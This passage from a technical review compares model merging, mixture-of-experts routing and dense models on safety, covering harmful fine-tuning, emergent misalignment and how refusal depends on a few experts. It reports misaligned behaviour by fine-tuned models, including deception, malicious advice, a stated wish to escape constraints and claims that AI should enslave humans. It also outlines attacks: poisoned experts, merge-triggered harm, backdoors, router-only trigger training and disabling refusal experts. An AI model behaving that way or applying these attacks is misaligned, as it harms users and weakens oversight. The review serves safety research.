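| Source models alone | 97.9, 48.3 | 91.5, 64.8 | 91.6, 65.0, 80.0 |
| TIES, grid of settings | 89.3 | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| TIES, search on specialist questions | 79.8 | 61.6 | 49.1 |
| TIES, search on specialist and safety questions | 96.0 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| LM-Cocktail, specialist questions | 92.6 | 72.5 | 62.3 |
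| LM-Cocktail, specialist and safety questions | 94.1 | 74.4 | 65.3 |

The subtitle is too strong for the Llama pair. Every merge of that pair scored above 73.1, the midpoint between the two source models. Users would still notice the difference, since Llama alone gave about 36 unsafe answers and the TIES merge from the grid gave about 185. The subtitle fits the other models better. When the search used only specialist questions, the TIES merge of Mistral and MAmmoTH2 scored below MAmmoTH2 alone, and the three-model merge scored 49.1 although its least safe source model scored 65.0. Merging itself therefore reduced safety, beyond any harm passed on from the least safe model.

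These figures don't show what an equal average would do, because Hammoud and colleagues reported the merges with the highest accuracy in the specialist subject, and those settings may have favoured the less safe specialists. Replacing the artificial specialist questions with real ones raised the Llama pair's score from 79.8 to 89.7, without any safety data.

Their remedy treats safety as one more skill to preserve. An uncensored model writes harmful questions, the source models answer them, and Llama Guard 2 picks out the refusals. The specialists write and answer questions in their own subjects. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the evolutionary search looks for settings that minimise

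L = L_safety + αL_expert,

where each term measures how improbable the merged model finds the desired answers and α, set to 0.3, controls the importance of specialist skill. For the Llama pair, this raised the TIES score from 79.8 to 96.0, while accuracy on biomedical questions rose slightly, from 73.2 to 73.6 per cent. It worked less well elsewhere. The best three-model merge, made with DARE-TIES, reached 81.1, more than ten points below Mistral alone. The search can only reweight what the sources already contain, and Hammoud and colleagues acknowledge that it needs at least one safe model among them.

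### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that the outcome depends on what the other models contribute. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, reports a control test of all ten pairs of five task-specific models with aligned base models. The merged models complied with almost none of the AdvBench requests. Merging safe models is therefore not always harmful, although this result is an average over the ten pairs and covers only plain requests, without a jailbreak.

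*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examined a different kind of unsafe model, a base model not yet trained to follow instructions safely. The study merged Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their own base versions in proportions from 10 to 90 per cent. As the base model's share grew, scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and then settled around the base model's level, roughly 43 to 60 per cent. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 per cent for Qwen. The paper argues that such a blend is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone". Its measurements may support this for the two models tested, but "inherently" is too strong, because Hammoud and colleagues found merges less safe than any of the models combined in them.

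Zhou and Rodolà (2026) give the most detailed measurements of dilution in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task also behaves badly on unrelated questions. They used low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-14B or Llama-3.1-8B, trained to give bad medical or risky financial advice. They merged each unsafe adapter with a benign one, scaled to the same size, and measured how much of the broad misbehaviour remained. They also merged the medical and financial adapters with each other.

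| Partner's share of the merge | Qwen, benign partner | Qwen, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 89% | 77% | 92% |
| 25% | 51% | 84% | 30% | 86% |
| 40% | 10% | 96% | 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% | 1% | 92% |

The percentages for a benign partner compare the merged model with the original unsafe model, and those for a misaligned partner compare it with the weighted average of its two parents. An equal mix with a benign partner removed almost all of the misbehaviour, whereas a reduction in proportion to the unsafe adapter's share would have removed only half. Merging with a misaligned partner left nearly all of it in place, so the protection came from the benign partner's good behaviour, not from merging itself.

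One harmful model did not make these mixtures unsafe. The result may differ from the 2024 finding because the adapters added bad advice to base models that had given none, whereas the specialists that Hammoud and colleagues used often lacked refusals. If so, based on the two-weight example, the added behaviour should fade quickly and the missing refusals should return slowly. This explanation is speculative because the studies also used different models and tests, and Zhou and Rodolà merged only adapters, not full sets of weights.

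In their results, the narrow harm that the adapter had learned directly lasted longer than the broad misbehaviour. With a benign share of 40 per cent, the Qwen medical model kept 10 per cent of its broad misalignment but 37 per cent of its bad medical advice. Narrow harm outlasted broad harm by a statistically significant margin in 22 of 28 combinations of model and mixing share, and the reverse never happened. A company that tested the merged model only with general questions could therefore conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical answers.

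The amount of dilution also depended on what was merged and how. When Zhou and Rodolà used the benign retrieval adapter at its natural size, a share of only 10 per cent removed both kinds of harm. On Qwen, a partner with a 10 per cent share left 85 per cent of the broad misalignment under simple averaging but 48 per cent under TIES. TIES also removed more of the narrow behaviour, so its stronger effect was not specific to harm. Discarding small changes doesn't seem to explain the loss of misbehaviour, because 74 per cent of the broad misalignment remained when Zhou and Rodolà kept only the largest quarter of the Qwen adapter's changes, without any partner.

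Testing the source models separately does not guarantee that the merged model will be safe. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) shows that an attacker can prepare models that seem safe alone but give harmful answers after merging, at rates of up to 85.4 per cent. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger, can also survive merging.

### Merging and routing compared

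Hammoud and colleagues suspected in 2024 that MoE models might suffer from the same problems as merged ones. No published study appears to have tested the same unsafe model in both, so any comparison is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that one poisoned expert's harmfulness score fell from 96.73 to 0.77 inside an MoE model. Unlike Hammoud and colleagues, however, they studied a deliberate attack, and they used smaller models, different prompts and a newer classifier. Averaging Kim and colleagues' four source models would allow a direct comparison without any training.

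In a merged model, the harmful change acts on every token at a fixed strength, whereas in an MoE model its strength depends on the router. The router can protect users by giving the harmful expert little weight, but an attacker can exploit it by designing an expert that attracts harmful requests, which can then receive far more than an even share of the weight. This attack doesn't apply to merged models because they have no router. However, the attention components of a composed MoE model may also be merged, in which case unsafe changes to them affect every token.

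Removal is much easier with separate experts. The owner can delete the suspect blocks or stop the router from choosing them, though neither step reverses changes in merged attention components. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses removable experts this way for hazardous knowledge. The builder of a simple weighted merge can also undo it by subtracting the unsafe contribution, if they kept the source model and its λ. In the earlier example, this gives 0.525 − 0.02 = 0.505. With TIES, they would have to repeat the merge, since each model affects which of the others' changes survive. Someone who downloaded only the merged model can't subtract the contribution or repeat the merge. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtraction can also be misused, because removing the task vector for safety can leave an unaligned model.

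It's also hard to trace a harmful answer to its source in a merged model. A merged weight of 0.525 could have come from countless combinations of four source weights. A builder who still has the sources can make four new merges, each leaving out a different model, and see when the harm disappears. This is laborious with many sources, and it may mislead if the harm arises only from a combination of them. An MoE model offers more direct evidence because its owner can record which experts process each token. When Kim and colleagues did this for their purpose-built attack, the poisoned expert's average routing weight over the first four tokens of harmful answers exceeded 0.33 in 11 of 28 layers. Such a record shows which experts were active, but proving that one of them caused the answer would require running the model again without that expert.

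The repairs for merged models that use the fewest resources involve more merging. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a fine-tuned model with its earlier version reduces the loss of safety without extra safety data. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues merge in layers from a safe model only where the fine-tuned layers have departed from safe behaviour. Hammoud and colleagues' search needed 100 rounds of testing and no updates to individual weights. All these methods require a safe model to borrow from.

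Repairing an MoE model can take even less training if updating only the routers is enough, but with two or more poisoned experts, Kim and colleagues had to train about 1.2 billion parameters. Merging the same four models would produce a dense model of about 3.2 billion parameters. Retraining all of it for safety would update more parameters than that partial MoE repair but far fewer than retraining the whole MoE model.

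## Harmful fine-tuning of dense and sparse models compared

In harmful fine-tuning, an attacker continues training a finished model on harmful examples. Any of the model's parameters may change, whereas a poisoned expert or an unsafe merge partner starts out as one bad component among good ones. The attacker doesn't always need the weights, because companies such as OpenAI and Google offer fine-tuning as a service on data that customers supply.

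A sparse mixture-of-experts (MoE) model might withstand harmful fine-tuning better than a dense one if the harmful examples changed only the experts that process them. Results so far depend heavily on the training data. Some MoE models showed little general misbehaviour after training on insecure computer code, but in other experiments MoE models complied with most harmful requests after training on a few hundred openly harmful answers.

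### An early comparison

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) compared MoE models with dense ones that use a similar number of parameters per token in *MoE-RBench*. They paired MoLM models, which activate 350 or 700 million parameters, with dense Pythia models of 410 million and 1.4 billion. They paired LlamaMoE models, which activate 3 to 3.5 billion, with the dense OpenLlama-3B. They trained each model for one pass over about 50,000 general instructions, with anything related to safety removed, and then sent it harmful requests from four collections. Three automated tools scored the answers: a reward model that grades harm from 0 to 4, Llama Guard, and OpenAI's moderation service.

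The MoE models were about as safe as the dense ones, and their advantage was clearest in the smallest pair. Design choices within a family also affected safety. The average safety scores of the best and worst MoLM models differed by 3.29 per cent, and those of the best and worst LlamaMoE models by 2.96 per cent.

This comparison is now mainly of historical interest. The models were small and had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment couldn't show whether sparse design helps a model keep refusing them. The larger pair, LlamaMoE and OpenLlama, was also poorly matched, because LlamaMoE's developers built it by splitting the feed-forward blocks of LLaMA-2-7B, whereas OpenLlama is a separate model. Chen and colleagues found a more consistent MoE advantage of about two percentage points in robustness to adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, but they tested text classification,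 not harmful requests.

### Broad harm from narrow training

Interest in the comparison revived with the discovery of emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and asserted that AI should enslave humans. About 20 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, compared with none from a control model trained on secure code.

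An MoE model could plausibly limit this kind of spread. If code tokens mostly go to certain experts, training on insecure code will mostly change those experts and not the ones that handle ordinary conversation. A dense model uses the same parameters for code and conversation.

In *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, Doan and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. The sparser the model, the less emergent misalignment they observed, and they suggest sparsity as a "lever for containment".

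Three models are too few to support that suggestion. If sparsity had no effect, the three rates would still fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Adding a second dataset helps little, because a model that resists one dataset for reasons unrelated to sparsity may well resist the other too.

The models differ in more than sparsity. Mixtral uses two of eight experts in each layer, gpt-oss-20b four of 32, and Qwen3-30B-A3B eight of 128. Mistral released Mixtral in 2023, while other developers released the two sparser models in 2025. The sparser models were also trained to reason step by step before answering, and they probably had more safety training. Any of these other differences could produce the same correlation.

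Susceptibility varies a good deal even when the architecture stays the same. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* notes that the original effect was especially prominent in GPT-4o and, among models with public weights, in Qwen-Coder-32B, which is dense. Training data also matter. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and found more misalignment than with insecure code. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

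*When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts in the standard test substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment. A difference between two models tested in separate studies, such as 20 per cent against 1 per cent, is therefore weak evidence about architecture. GPT-4o is an especially poor stand-in for a dense model because OpenAI has never published its design.

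### The Nemotron experiment

In a small experiment from January 2026, two researchers found almost no emergent misalignment in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, an MoE model that activates about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters. They trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, once with low-rank adapters and once by updating every parameter, and repeated both runs with secure code as a control. They saved 34 intermediate versions, then asked each version and the original model 24 questions, 50 times each, which produced 42,000 answers.

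The worst version gave 7 misaligned answers out of 1,200 (0.58 per cent), and by the end of the same run the number had fallen to one. Chance is enough to explain this pattern, though the researchers wondered whether the model had passed through a vulnerable period in mid-training. The eight versions saved during that run gave an average of 3.5 misaligned answers each. If the true rate had never changed, about four in ten such runs would still include a version with seven or more.

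The low rates are encouraging, but they can't be attributed to the mixture-of-experts design. The study had no dense model for comparison and only one training run per condition. GPT-4.1-mini judged nine of the versions, while the researchers checked the other 26 by keyword search and by reading answers. Nemotron also combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry information along the text in a compressed state, so it differs from an ordinary transformer in more than its routing. The researchers didn't report how often the trained model wrote insecure code, and a model that had failed to learn that narrow task would show no broad misalignment, whatever its architecture.

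A low average can also hide misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless conversation. On the usual questions, fewer than 0.4 per cent of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture. But when a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) mentioned coding, misalignment rose with the share of insecure code.

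The same study found this effect in DeepSeek-V3.1, an MoE model that activates about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. That makes it sparser than any of the three models Doan and colleagues tested, so high sparsity doesn't prevent a model from learning conditional misalignment.

Nemotron may have shown a weak form of a similar effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, nine of 10,800 answers expressed a wish to be free of constraints, and eight of those nine were in JSON, a data format that programmers use. The secure-code versions gave no such answers. Nine answers are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason to include coding contexts when repeating the experiment.

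### Dense and MoE pairs trained on mathematics

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, Yan, Xu and He (2025) trained dense and MoE models on mathematics problems and tested them on harmful requests. For the revised version, *When Thinking Backfires*, they chose four pairs of dense and sparse models and tried to match them in training data, release date and active parameters. This comes closer to a fair comparison than the studies of insecure code do.

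The largest of Yan and colleagues' three mathematics collections was GSM8K, which contains over 7,400 school problems with worked answers. As a control, they kept the story in each problem but replaced the calculation with a question that the model could answer by copying from the text, such as what a girl sold to her friends. They measured harmfulness with HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests. GPT-4.1 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted grades of 3 or more as harmful. The table gives the change in the share of answers that were harmful, in percentage points.

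| Dense model / MoE model | Dense, mathematics | MoE, mathematics | Dense, copying | MoE, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.29 | −0.42 | −4.77 | −4.39 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.70 | −0.05 | −2.18 | −3.66 |
| Phi3.5-Mini / Phi3.5-MoE | +5.75 | 0.00 | −0.55 | −5.32 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | +11.28 | +16.64 | +7.16 | +13.31 |

On average, mathematics training raised harmfulness by 6.5 points in the dense models and 4.0 in the MoE models. Three of the MoE models hardly changed, but Mixtral's harmfulness rose more than that of any other model in the table. The OLMo pair is the most closely matched in active parameters, with about one billion each, and its two results differ by 0.7 points, or about two answers in 300.

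The MoE models compare slightly better with the dense ones once the effect of the copying control is subtracted, which leaves the part of the change that comes from learning to reason and not from fine-tuning as such. This part is smaller for the MoE model in every pair, including Mixtral's: 4.0 points against 5.1 for OLMo, 3.6 against 10.9 for Qwen, 5.3 against 6.3 for Phi and 3.3 against 4.1 for Mistral. Only the Qwen gap is clearly larger than measurement noise. The other three are about one point, and Yan and colleagues say that repeated measurements of the same model can vary by almost as much.

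The advantage also depends on the training set. Average harmfulness rose less in the MoE group than in the dense group on all three mathematics collections, but more on two edited versions of GSM8K, one with careless reasoning removed from the worked answers and one with it added. Mixtral did worse than Mistral-7B on all five sets.

Model family can affect harmfulness more than architecture does. Before any fine-tuning, Mixtral, an MoE model, gave harmful answers to 34.6 per cent of the requests, and the dense Qwen3-4B did so for 10.8 per cent. Comparing only these two would make MoE models look about three times as harmful as dense ones.

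The choice of dense counterpart matters too, even within one family. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about as many active parameters as Qwen3-4B but about as many in total as the dense Qwen3-32B. Yan and colleagues compared the Qwen3 models without fine-tuning, with their step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the harmful share was:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
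|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 13.5% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3-8B (dense) | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-32B (dense) | 4.5% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 10.5% | 15.3% |

The large dense model is the safest of the four with reasoning off but the least safe with reasoning on, when the MoE model is the safest. The MoE model's increase of 4.8 points is close to the 4.5 points for the dense model with eight billion parameters, so these results don't show that sparse models are especially resistant.

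### The claim about separate neurons

In the early version of the paper, Yan and colleagues suggested why MoE models might be safer. They recorded which neurons responded most to mathematics problems and which to harmful requests, and took the top 100 for each. In Qwen3-4B, every layer contained neurons on both lists, whereas 83.3 per cent of layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B contained none. They inferred that different experts in the MoE model handle reasoning and safety, so strengthening one disturbs the other less.

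A larger pool of neurons would produce much the same figure by chance, though it has since been used as evidence that MoE models are naturally compartmentalised. Each layer of Qwen3-4B has roughly 10,000 feed-forward neurons, while each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has roughly 100,000 across its 128 experts. Two random lists of 100 neurons per layer would have no neuron in common in 37 per cent of layers in the smaller model and 90 per cent in the larger one. If Yan and colleagues took their lists layer by layer, the 83.3 per cent they observed in the MoE model is slightly below what random selection would give.

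The revised paper replaces the figure with a more direct test. Switching off the neurons most associated with refusal raised the harmful share by 13.3 points on average and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 18.2 points. Switching off random neurons lowered the harmful share by 2.2 points and accuracy by 7.3 points. This is good evidence that the two abilities share neurons in the models tested. Yan and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifts those neurons in four dense models. They did not test whether MoE models separate the abilities better, leaving that to later work.

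### Openly harmful data and routing drift

Training on harmful requests paired with compliant answers has a much stronger effect. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) tested eight MoE models with 7 to 141 billion parameters in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*. They published this work at ICLR 2026 under the title *SafeMoE*, which is also the name of their defence. Some of them also worked on the poisoned-expert experiment.

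The three smallest models were trained on 500 harmful examples mixed with 5,000 ordinary ones, which were summaries of conversations. The five larger models were trained on 500 harmful examples alone. The scores below give the percentage of answers to harmful requests from JailbreakBench that Llama Guard 4 labelled unsafe.

| Model | Share of parameters active | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the defence |
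|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 19% | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 19% | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15% | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 2 | 84 | 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11% | 1 | 67 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16% | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16% | 7 | 79 | 3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 28% | 7 | 78 | 8 |

Sparse design did not protect any of these models. Among the five fine-tuned on the same purely harmful data, the sparsest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had the lowest score afterward, but Mixtral-8x22B, by far the least sparse, had the second lowest. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Llama 4 Scout both activate one in sixteen of their routed experts, but scored 67 and 79.

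The insecure-code study also tested two of these models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B reportedly gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time in that study, even when training updated all its parameters.

Kim, Song and colleagues believe that MoE models are particularly vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning because their safety depends on sending harmful requests to certain experts. They propose that fine-tuning causes routing to drift away from those experts. Their results show that MoE models are vulnerable, but not that they are more vulnerable than dense models, because the comparison lacks a dense model trained on the same data.

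To measure drift, they compare the router's weights for the last token of a harmful request before and after fine-tuning. If pᵢ is the original weight of expert i and qᵢ the new one, the drift in a layer is

D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the weights have not changed. Suppose four experts originally had weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changed them to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Then D = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.25, because the two unchanged experts contribute nothing.

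In three models, drift and harmfulness both grew during training, even when the training data were ordinary instructions, though less than with harmful data. This correlation is easy to over-interpret, because almost any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate.

The defence gives stronger evidence because it changes the drift deliberately. Before fine-tuning, the defender records the router weights for 100 harmful requests. During fine-tuning, the defender periodically adds training steps to reduce D on those requests. This added about 2 per cent to the training time for OLMoE and reduced accuracy on the customer's task only slightly. When Kim, Song and colleagues let fine-tuning change every parameter of OLMoE, including the experts, the defence still cut harmfulness from 58 to 2.

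Adding safe examples to the training data is a simpler defence, but it worked less well, leaving OLMoE at 46, Qwen1.5-MoE at 11 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite at 25 in the summarisation test. Drift was largest in the upper layers, and protecting only the upper half of OLMoE worked about as well as protecting every layer.

The choice of experts may not be what kept these models safe. A router's decision depends on the vector it receives, which has already passed through attention and all the earlier layers. Training that restores the old routing can do so partly by restoring the old vectors, and that alone might preserve refusals. A defender could constrain the vectors of a dense model in a similar way. To separate the two explanations, researchers could force a harmfully fine-tuned model to use its original routing on harmful requests and see whether it refuses again without further training.

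Changes in routing can alter a model's behaviour without any change to the experts. In *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, researchers froze the experts in OLMoE and trained only the routers on contaminated data. The model learned to produce a target behaviour about 99.8 per cent of the time when a trigger appeared in the prompt, while its accuracy on clean prompts stayed the same. Blocking the expert towards which the trigger shifted routing reduced the behaviour.

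### Resisting insecure code but not harmful answers

A model can resist emergent misalignment and still be easy to corrupt with openly harmful data. Examples of insecure code don't determine how a model should behave in conversation, so the model can fit them either by learning only to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general, which also leads to insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow solution but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. If an MoE model has experts that mostly process code, it may learn the narrow solution more easily.

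A model fine-tuned on harmful requests paired with compliant answers is much less able to learn a narrow solution. The training examples closely resemble the safety test, so a model that learns from them will do badly on that test regardless of how the rest of its behaviour changes.

Suppose a layer's experts divide their work more neatly than real experts do, with A and B processing code while C and D process harmful requests and produce refusals. An expert learns directly only from the tokens it processes. Training on insecure code therefore changes A and B, and the model keeps refusing harmful requests. Training on harmful answers changes C and D, so the model stops refusing but programs as well as before. The separation protects the refusals only when the training data goes to other experts.

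The tests also differ. In studies of emergent misalignment, researchers mostly ask a model open questions, such as what it would wish for, and count malicious or deceptive answers. Kim, Song and colleagues sent harmful requests and counted how many the models complied with. A model could give ordinary answers to the open questions and still explain how to commit fraud when asked.

If the results on insecure code occur because the harm is contained in certain experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B should still write insecure code about as often as a dense model with the same training, while behaving better on other tasks. Zhou and Rodolà found a similar pattern in merged adapters, where bad medical advice outlasted general misbehaviour.

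### Sparsity or weaker training?

Sparser models may also show less emergent misalignment because the same fine-tuning data train each expert less. In a dense model, every feed-forward block learns from every token. With even routing, an expert in Mixtral-8x7B processes a quarter of the tokens, one in gpt-oss-20b an eighth, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B a sixteenth. If all three were trained on the same 6,000 examples, each expert in the sparsest model would therefore learn from the fewest tokens. That could produce the correlation that Doan and colleagues observed even if the experts did not confine the misalignment.

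The fine-tuning method could strengthen or weaken this effect. Yan and colleagues attached low-rank adapters to the attention layers and feed-forward blocks. Adapters on attention learn from every token even in an MoE model, so harm learned there could spread as it does in a dense model. If they had trained only the attention layers, the experts could not have stored any of the harm, and the comparison would have given little evidence about them.

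A better experiment would train all the models until they wrote insecure code equally often, then measure their general behaviour. Studies usually give every model the same number of examples instead, so when a model behaves well, it is unclear whether it learned the harmful behaviour without the harm spreading or never learned it. Ideally, the models would have the same pre-training data and safety training and differ only in how many experts they activate. Building such a set is expensive, but researchers can study part of the question in a single model by training chosen experts and freezing the rest. Doan and colleagues included an experiment of this kind, fine-tuning specific experts on misaligned data. Because such runs share the same model family, size and earlier safety training, differences between them can be attributed to the choice of experts much more safely than differences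 between Mixtral and Qwen can be attributed to sparsity.

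## How far refusal depends on a few experts

An MoE model can also become harmful if it loses a safety-critical expert, which is one whose removal markedly changes how often the model refuses harmful requests. If refusal depends on a few such experts, sparse design makes safety more fragile.

Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) argued in *SAFEx* that refusal depends on a few experts, and called this "positional vulnerability". Their results support a weaker claim than the headline figure suggests.

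### How SAFEx selects experts

Lai and colleagues collected three sets of prompts: harmful requests, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks, and harmless requests. For each set, they counted how often each expert in each layer processed a token.

These counts depend on the prompts, so an expert might rank highly only because one sample contained many questions about fraud. Lai and colleagues therefore drew several samples from each set, listed the most used experts in each sample, and kept only those that appeared on every list. If three samples gave the lists {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, F} and {A, B, C, F}, only A and B would remain. The idea comes from stability selection, a statistical technique for finding variables that matter regardless of the sample.

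They then compared the stable lists and identified two groups of experts. They believed that the experts active on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks detect harmful content, and that those active only on the plain requests control the response. They reasoned that models refuse plain requests more often than jailbreaks, so experts active only on plain requests may help produce refusals.

Neither definition uses the harmless prompts, so an expert could be in the first group only because it handles common grammar. An expert could also be in the second group only because jailbreaks are written in a different style from direct requests. In a collection that Meng and colleagues used, jailbreaks averaged 109 words, about nine times the length of direct requests. The groups' names therefore needed to be tested against what the experts do.

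For the detection group, Lai and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using a single expert's output. These classifiers did better than ones trained on randomly chosen nearby experts, so the detection experts carry information about harmfulness, though the model may not use it. For the control group, Lai and colleagues disabled the experts and counted refusals, which tests more directly whether refusal depends on them.

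### What a fall of 22 per cent means

The table gives refusal rates on harmful requests before and after they disabled the control group, and on jailbreaks with every expert working.

| Model | Experts disabled | Routed experts in total | Before | After | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
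| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

The abstract published at the NeurIPS conference reports that disabling 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B "reduces the refusal rate by 22%". This is a fall of 22 percentage points, from 93.6 to 71.6 per cent, or 23.5 per cent in relative terms. For every 1,000 harmful requests, the number that the model failed to refuse more than quadrupled, from 64 to 284. The damaged model still refused about seven requests in ten, so refusal depends heavily, but not entirely, on these 12 experts.

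The 12 experts are 0.2 per cent of the model's 6,144. Lai and colleagues chose them because they were activated often, so their share of active experts is probably well above 0.2 per cent. The model activates eight experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token. If all 12 were active on every token, they would make up 3.1 per cent of the active experts, so their true share must be lower than that.

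Disabling any 12 frequently used experts might damage the model enough to reduce refusals, and Lai and colleagues report no test with randomly chosen experts. But when their method ran without repeated sampling, it picked 15 experts, and disabling those reduced refusals by only 7 points, so which experts were disabled mattered more than how many.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, add the missing comparison with random experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they disabled either random experts or the five or ten experts most active on safety-related prompts. Disabling the most active experts reduced safety more in most settings. But on a harder set of jailbreaks, disabling random experts also made Qwen considerably less safe, so part of the safety loss in such experiments may come from general damage to the model.

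If disabling experts also made some of Qwen's answers incoherent, the increase in useful harmful answers would be smaller than 22 points.

*GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in eight MoE models depended on at most 2.9 per cent of the neurons in the targeted expert layers.

### Evidence that refusal is more distributed

Siddiky (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models in a university course project, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*. Siddiky recorded Mixtral's routing on ten harmful and ten harmless prompts. Of the model's 256 experts, counting each layer separately, the busiest 174 accounted for 80 per cent of the routing on harmful prompts, compared with 176 on harmless ones. If routing were perfectly even, reaching 80 per cent would take 205 experts. Siddiky classed 216 of the 256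 as shared between the two kinds of prompt and described safety-relevant routing as "subtle, depth-dependent, and distributed".

Siddiky then disabled five experts that the model used more for harmless prompts than for harmful ones. Refusals fell from 24 to 14 out of 100 harmful requests. In a second test, Siddiky chose five experts by how strongly their router weights affected the model's predictions, and refusals fell from 34 to 22.

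The word "distributed" does not fit these results well. In Siddiky's two tests, disabling 2 per cent of Mixtral's experts reduced its refusals by 42 per cent and 35 per cent. Disabling Lai and colleagues' two experts reduced them by 28 per cent. Siddiky's figures are noisy, though. With nothing disabled, Mixtral refused 24 times in the first test and 34 times in the second, a difference as large as the first intervention's effect. In the first test, 18 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 8 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. A split at least as uneven as the second test's 15 to 3 would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

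Siddiky didn't disable random experts for comparison either. Harmless prompts used the disabled experts more than harmful prompts did, so those experts don't seem to be specialized for refusal, and general damage to the model could again explain part of the drop in refusals.

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) examined how a refusal develops from layer to layer in Sarvam-30B, an MoE model for English and Indian languages. The model often answers harmful requests in Hindi or Tamil that it refuses in English. It has 19 layers, numbered from 0, and 18 of them have experts.

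By layer 11, the model represents harmful content in nearly the same way in every language tested. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan found a direction in the model's vectors that separates harmful from harmless prompts. The cosine similarity between the English direction and the Indian-language ones was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. When they strengthened this signal at layer 10 for every word of the answer, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13 per cent of cases. Much of the decision to refuse therefore depends on a signal that is present before the experts in the last layers run.

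The late layers turn that signal into a refusal. Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each part of the model raised or lowered its score for refusal words. By their estimate, the experts in the last layer raised the score by 9.5, and attention in the same layer lowered it by 8.9. Most of the positive contribution came from the last layer's shared expert and a handful of routed experts in layers 15 and 16.

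This account is compatible with a milder version of Lai and colleagues' claim. A few late experts could be necessary for putting a refusal into words even though earlier layers have largely determined that the model will refuse. A partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B also found that late experts pushed towards refusal and attention pushed against it about equally. That version of Qwen didn't reason step by step before answering, so the check couldn't test how the decision develops while the model writes.

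Lists of safety-critical experts may also apply to only one language, so experts that support refusal in English may contribute little to refusing a request in Tamil. English shared five to seven of its ten most harm-related experts with each Indian language at layer 11, but at most two at the last layer.

### Why the studies disagree

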